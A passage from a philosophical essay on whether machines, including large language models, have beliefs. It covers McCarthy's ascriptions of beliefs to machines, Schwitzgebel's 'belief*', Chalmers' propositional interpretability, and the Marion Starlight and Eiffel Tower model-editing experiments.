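They could answer that C is already part of our ordinary concept of belief. But philosophers who claim to describe this concept give very different accounts of it. Stich notes that he, Ramsey and Garon took common sense to require separate inner states for separate beliefs. Clark thinks common sense doesn't require this, but does require concepts and consciousness. This much disagreement makes it doubtful that common sense contains a definite condition.

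Perhaps scientists will discover C. Stich quotes William Lycan, who thinks that "belief", like "water" and "tiger", refers to a natural kind, though one we don't yet understand. Lycan expects it to be "some kind of information-bearing inner state of a sentient being", which would include both representation and experience. He accepts that common sense may be wrong about much of the rest. Stich and his colleagues objected that on this approach almost nothing could turn out not to exist. We could equally say that phlogiston is real and that chemists now call it oxygen. Stich later decided that this objection was a mistake, because when a theory is badly wrong about the things it describes, there may be no correct account of what its words refer to. If he is right about belief, there may be no C for scientists to discover.

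The best answer is probably to begin with what we want from ascriptions of belief. If we want them to explain how a person can draw a new conclusion from things she learned years apart, then a believer needs states that she can reuse. The lookup machine fails this condition because it has no such states, and we can choose the condition without mentioning the machine. If we mainly want to know what it is like to be the person, we have a reason to require experience. So C need not be arbitrary, but it will depend on our purposes. A supporter who wants a single C has to argue that one purpose matters most.

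### Too strong or too weak

The mixed view might also turn out to be just one of the positions it is supposed to combine. If C requires an inner sentence for every belief, with the same content as the belief, then C alone settles what *x* believes, and interpretation adds nothing. If C requires only what Dennett means by inner representation, then everything that satisfies clause 2 will also satisfy clause 1, and the mixed view is the same as ascriptivism.

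But many conditions lie between these extremes. C adds something to the rule if something we can interpret could fail to meet C. We still need interpretation if meeting C doesn't settle what *x* believes. The demand for reusable representations passes both tests, since the lookup machine fails to meet it, while all the customers in the café meet it and we still have to work out what they believe. So does the demand for experience. A zombie doesn't meet it, and knowing that someone has experiences doesn't tell us whether she worries about the future of democracy.

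Someone might still call the mixed view a kind of realism if its C excludes the lookup machine, but this is realism only about believers, which was always half of the view. Cameron divides philosophers by whether they think a thinker must have a particular sort of internal organisation. She counts Block among those who do, even though he only rules out some kinds of processing. A supporter of the mixed view who puts organisation into C belongs with Block, but can still deny that particular beliefs are inner states.

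Cameron also describes a position that is easily mistaken for the mixed view. On this position, only behaviour matters to our concept of thought, but the laws of nature allow the right behaviour to come only from a certain kind of interior. Its supporter could agree with a supporter of the mixed view about every creature they ever met. They would disagree about a machine that ran on Block's table in a world whose different laws made it possible. The first would have to accept that the machine had beliefs, while the second could still say that it had none.

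## What the positions say about robots and language models

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that engineers already had practical reasons to ascribe beliefs to machines. Suppose a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many people, won't run a user's program. The engineer might ask whether the system believes that the user doesn't want to run the program, that the program has only just run, or that the user has used up his quota. McCarthy says she can often test these guesses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works. Even if she has the system's complete program, she usually can't observe its state, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow.

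McCarthy thought it was legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expressed the same information about the machine as it would about a person, whether or not the ascription was useful. His simplest thermostat can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and it has the goal that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without these ascriptions, but he still thought they were legitimate.

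### Matching beliefs to states

To say which ascriptions are correct, McCarthy starts with a formula:

*B*(*s*, *p*): when the machine is in state *s*, it believes that *p*.

Anyone could fill this in by matching sentences to states however she liked, so he lists what makes one way of matching them better than another:

- The machine believes the obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs.
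- Its beliefs change for good reasons, such as a new observation, and not too quickly.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine mostly does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- It believes what it asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- We ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for its behaviour and its changes of state.

Under the last rule, stones have no beliefs, because they don't do anything that needs explaining. If several ways of matching are reasonably good, the machine has only the beliefs that all of them assign to it.

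McCarthy compares working out a system's beliefs to breaking a code. A cipher that turns a long coded message into sensible English is almost certainly the right one, but a very short message might have two solutions. He therefore doubts that complicated systems would often have two very different and equally good interpretations, a possibility that Dennett and Curry allow. A thermostat is more like a very short message, which may be why it is so hard to say what its beliefs are about.

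McCarthy calls his definition structural rather than behavioural, because it assigns beliefs to internal states. But it doesn't require the machine to store sentences or to process information in any particular way. The internal state of Block's lookup machine is its place in the table, and we could match each place with whatever Aunt Bertha would believe at that point in the conversation. This matching seems to satisfy McCarthy's rules, so his definition doesn't exclude the kind of mechanism that worried Block.

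### Belief with an asterisk

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Most then receive further training that rewards more useful or accurate answers. They can discuss far more subjects than McCarthy's machines could. A behaviourist who thinks belief requires bodily action will deny that a model has beliefs if it only produces text. One who thinks linguistic dispositions are enough may accept that it does.

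Schwitzgebel needs to know something else, because on his view something without conscious experience is at best an in-between believer. He expects researchers to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time. Meanwhile people will want to talk about what machines "know" and "think", so he introduces a substitute that he calls belief*. It requires the behavioural dispositions of a believer, along with cognitive dispositions that we can explain in terms of behaviour, but no experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it roughly meets five conditions:

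1. It consistently gives this answer when someone asks directly.
2. It frequently produces text that states this or fits with it when the matter is relevant to something else.
3. It rarely produces text that denies it, denies something that obviously follows from it, or would suggest ignorance if a person had written it.
4. It commonly draws obvious conclusions from this and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is about to write.
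5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence that Paris isn't the capital.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought language models didn't generally meet these conditions. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs, it sometimes favoured one, sometimes the other, and sometimes neither. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. Developers have since replaced both models, so these answers are little evidence of how consistent current models are.

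Schwitzgebel found language models very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, though he refers readers who doubt this to *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026) by Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla. He doesn't think there is a sharp line between a model's beliefs* and its "wobbly responding", and he thinks we should ask only whether an ascription is good enough for our purposes.

Mistakes alone don't show that a model lacks beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that people give many wrong answers too. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, this suggests a false belief. If its answer depends on the question's wording, it may be more like Geraldine, who is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes marijuana.

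We also have to decide whose answers to compare. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, an abstract for a talk, Chalmers suggests that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If he is right, then when a model prefers waffles in one conversation and eggs in another, we may have two speakers who disagree rather than one who is inconsistent. But if a speaker contradicted itself about cobalt within a single answer, that would still count against it.

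### Dropping the asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects belief* to become especially useful for robots. Suppose a nurse's assistant robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone moved them while it was away. If it rolls to the drawer, announces that the pills should be there and starts to search, it will be natural to say that it thought they were in the drawer. Psychologists use a similar test to find out whether children understand that others can have false beliefs.

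Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce. They will say that the robot "believes" the pills are in the drawer, loosely at first, and eventually this use will become the word's literal meaning. Philosophers who still ask whether the robot really believes this will seem to be quibbling.

Schwitzgebel may well be right, but his forecast is about how people will use the word "believe". People once used "computer" for someone who did calculations for a living, and now use it for machines. Nobody had to discover that the machines were like those people in any way beyond doing calculations. If "believe" changes in the same way, "The robot believes the pills are in the drawer" may become true without anyone learning anything new about the robot. Schwitzgebel accepts this. He says that in our present language such robots would be at best in-between believers,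 and that people would need other words for debates about consciousness.

Chalmers has a similar notion called quasi-belief. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025), he defines it exactly as interpretivists define belief, but as a stipulation rather than a theory of what belief is. A representationalist can therefore accept that a model has quasi-beliefs and still deny that it has beliefs. She can say the same about belief*, which even the lookup machine could have.

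### Who is Marion Starlight?

Other philosophers ask whether models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because the biographer used it to refer to him, so the photocopier doesn't need any beliefs about Shakespeare.

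This can also explain how models produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. A simple program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its records, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The program takes the name from one human author and the sentence structure from another.

The explanation is harder to apply to names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before. In a second example, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters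 and names its parts, so neither the names nor the parts existed before. Lederman and Mahowald say they haven't established how reliably models can do this, and ask what would follow if models can.

We can set out their argument like this:

1. If interpretationism is true, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well.
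2. The hypothesis that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains well how it uses the name, and how it would answer further questions.
3. So, if interpretationism is true, its use of the name is evidence that it has such attitudes.
4. It is reasonable to have some confidence that interpretationism is true.
5. So anyone with this confidence should become more confident that the model has attitudes.

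A good explanation, in their sense, is much simpler than its rivals and makes accurate predictions in many circumstances. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is not a good explanation of its fall, because gravity explains the fall at least as simply and gives better predictions.

The conclusion may call for only a small change of mind. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that interpretationism is true. If it is true, the example raises her estimate of the chance that the model has attitudes from 40 to 70 per cent. If it is false, her estimate is 10 per cent either way. Her overall estimates are:

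Before: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

After: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

She should be more confident than before that the model has attitudes, but still think that it probably has none. Lederman and Mahowald add that functionalists should count the example as some evidence of attitudes, since they may think that a good explanation in terms of beliefs suggests that the model has the right inner states.

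A defender of bibliotechnism might say that the new name gets its reference from human intentions. Perhaps the person who wrote the prompt intended whatever name the model produced to refer to the person the prompt described. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. They think appealing to the reader's intentions is more promising, but then it is hard to explain why words that the wind forms in the sand don't mean anything, since a reader could understand those too.

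*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects the assumption that the name "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, arguing that models lack the intentions that meaning requires. This would remove the puzzle about reference, but it would not explain why the model's answers about Marion Starlight fit Robespierre. An interpretationist can argue from this pattern without first deciding whether the name refers to him.

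The first premise is the more serious difficulty. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Someone who agrees will treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the theory. The lookup machine could also contain a consistent set of replies about Marion Starlight. An interpretationist who ascribes intentions to a language model because of such replies has to explain why the lookup machine lacks intentions, or accept that it has them.

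### Finding attitudes in the inner workings

Researchers can look inside language models in a way they can't look inside people. A model is a neural network whose inner workings consist of numbers. Its weights are mostly set during training, while its activations change with each input. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) report Goldstein and Levinstein's point that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' interiors.

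Chalmers wants to use this access to find out what models believe and want, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Discovering which concepts are active isn't enough, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one. His long-term aim is a "thought logging" system that would take facts about a model's computations, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list its attitudes as they changed. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

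Chalmers presents this as a new version of radical interpretation. Davidson started from a speaker's behaviour, Lewis started from all the physical facts about the speaker, and Chalmers starts from the computational facts about a model.

This doesn't yet make mechanism part of what belief is. To work out a model's attitudes from its activations, we would also need a theory of what it takes for a system to have a given attitude. Chalmers describes several. On some, an inner state represents cats because it carries information about cats, so facts about that state help to make the belief what it is. On interpretivist theories, a system's attitudes depend on its behaviour, so its activations would be useful mainly for predicting what it would do.

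Chalmers doesn't choose between these theories, though he thinks a complete one will probably need to consider both what information a state carries and how the system uses it. He denies that a system needs a language of thought to have attitudes. He also thinks there are several notions of belief, so disputes about which is the real one are partly verbal. For his purposes, researchers can study "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind and which even thermostats have. So he treats a system's inner workings as evidence of its attitudes and leaves open whether they are also part of what makes something a belief or other attitude.

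One of his examples is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a second and simpler program, to detect from the network's activations whether a particular square held a black tile. The probe's success showed that the activations carried this information, but not that the network used it. So they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, and the network began to choose moves that suited a white tile. This result is much better evidence than the probe's success that the network represents the board.

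It is still unclear exactly what the network represents. Friedman and Duede report that researchers get very different results if they label squares by whose turn it is instead of by colour. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect what most people believe, or what experts believe, because these are often the same sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting an inner representation as a belief: it should generally be accurate, cohere with other such representations, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model does. An early probe for truth failed on sentences containing "not", though later work found more general patterns in larger models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein consider both inner representations and dispositions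 to act. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether models use these representations to guide what they do.

Friedman and Duede object that even a representation that met all four criteria might not be a belief. A barrister may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case around it, without believing it. We can tell the difference by changing the circumstances. If she believes it, she will still think so at home, and new evidence may change her mind, but if she has only accepted it, she will stop relying on it when the trial is over. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones can't detect this difference, so they think researchers should also study what a model does in many conversations with different prompts, tools and stakes.

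This is a good objection to relying on current probes, but it doesn't show that belief consists in behaviour. Changing the circumstances might reveal which kind of inner state the barrister has. Researchers could also record a model's activations in all these conversations, and a representationalist would want them to.

### Does the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?

Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, a language model that normally completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer. They then restored the original activations in different places to see which brought the answer back. Apart from those just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer of the network mattered most. When researchers altered that layer so that it tended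 to produce "Rome", the model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. But the change didn't work in reverse, as the altered model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

To decide whether the edited model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an ascriptivist needs to know how it would answer a much wider range of questions. For example, she could check whether it would recommend seeing the tower and the Colosseum on the same afternoon, and whether it would still put the tower beside the Seine. If ascribing the belief makes sense of most of its answers, she can treat the failure in reverse as an exception. If it places the tower in Rome only when questions are worded in a few particular ways, she has little reason to ascribe the belief. She may also decide that the model is somewhere between believing and not believing. Knowing how the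 researchers edited it might help her predict its answers, but she doesn't need to find a particular inner state.

A representationalist needs to know whether the edit created an inner state that means that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and whether the model uses that state as a belief. The travel advice suggests that the altered layer contributes to more than one answer. The failure in reverse suggests that the layer may only link the words "Eiffel Tower" to the word "Rome". This isn't conclusive, since someone may know that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou and still be unable to say which country has Ouagadougou as its capital. The representationalist must also rule out that the state merely represents which word is likely to come next. Finding where to edit the model doesn't by itself settle any of these questions.

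A supporter of the mixed view needs to know whether the model meets her condition for being a believer. If she requires reusable representations, she can look for them in how the model handles any subject, and the edited layer needn't contain a separate representation of the belief about the Eiffel Tower. If she finds them, she can then ask the ascriptivist's questions about the tower. If she requires conscious experience, she can't learn from the model's answers about the tower whether it has any.
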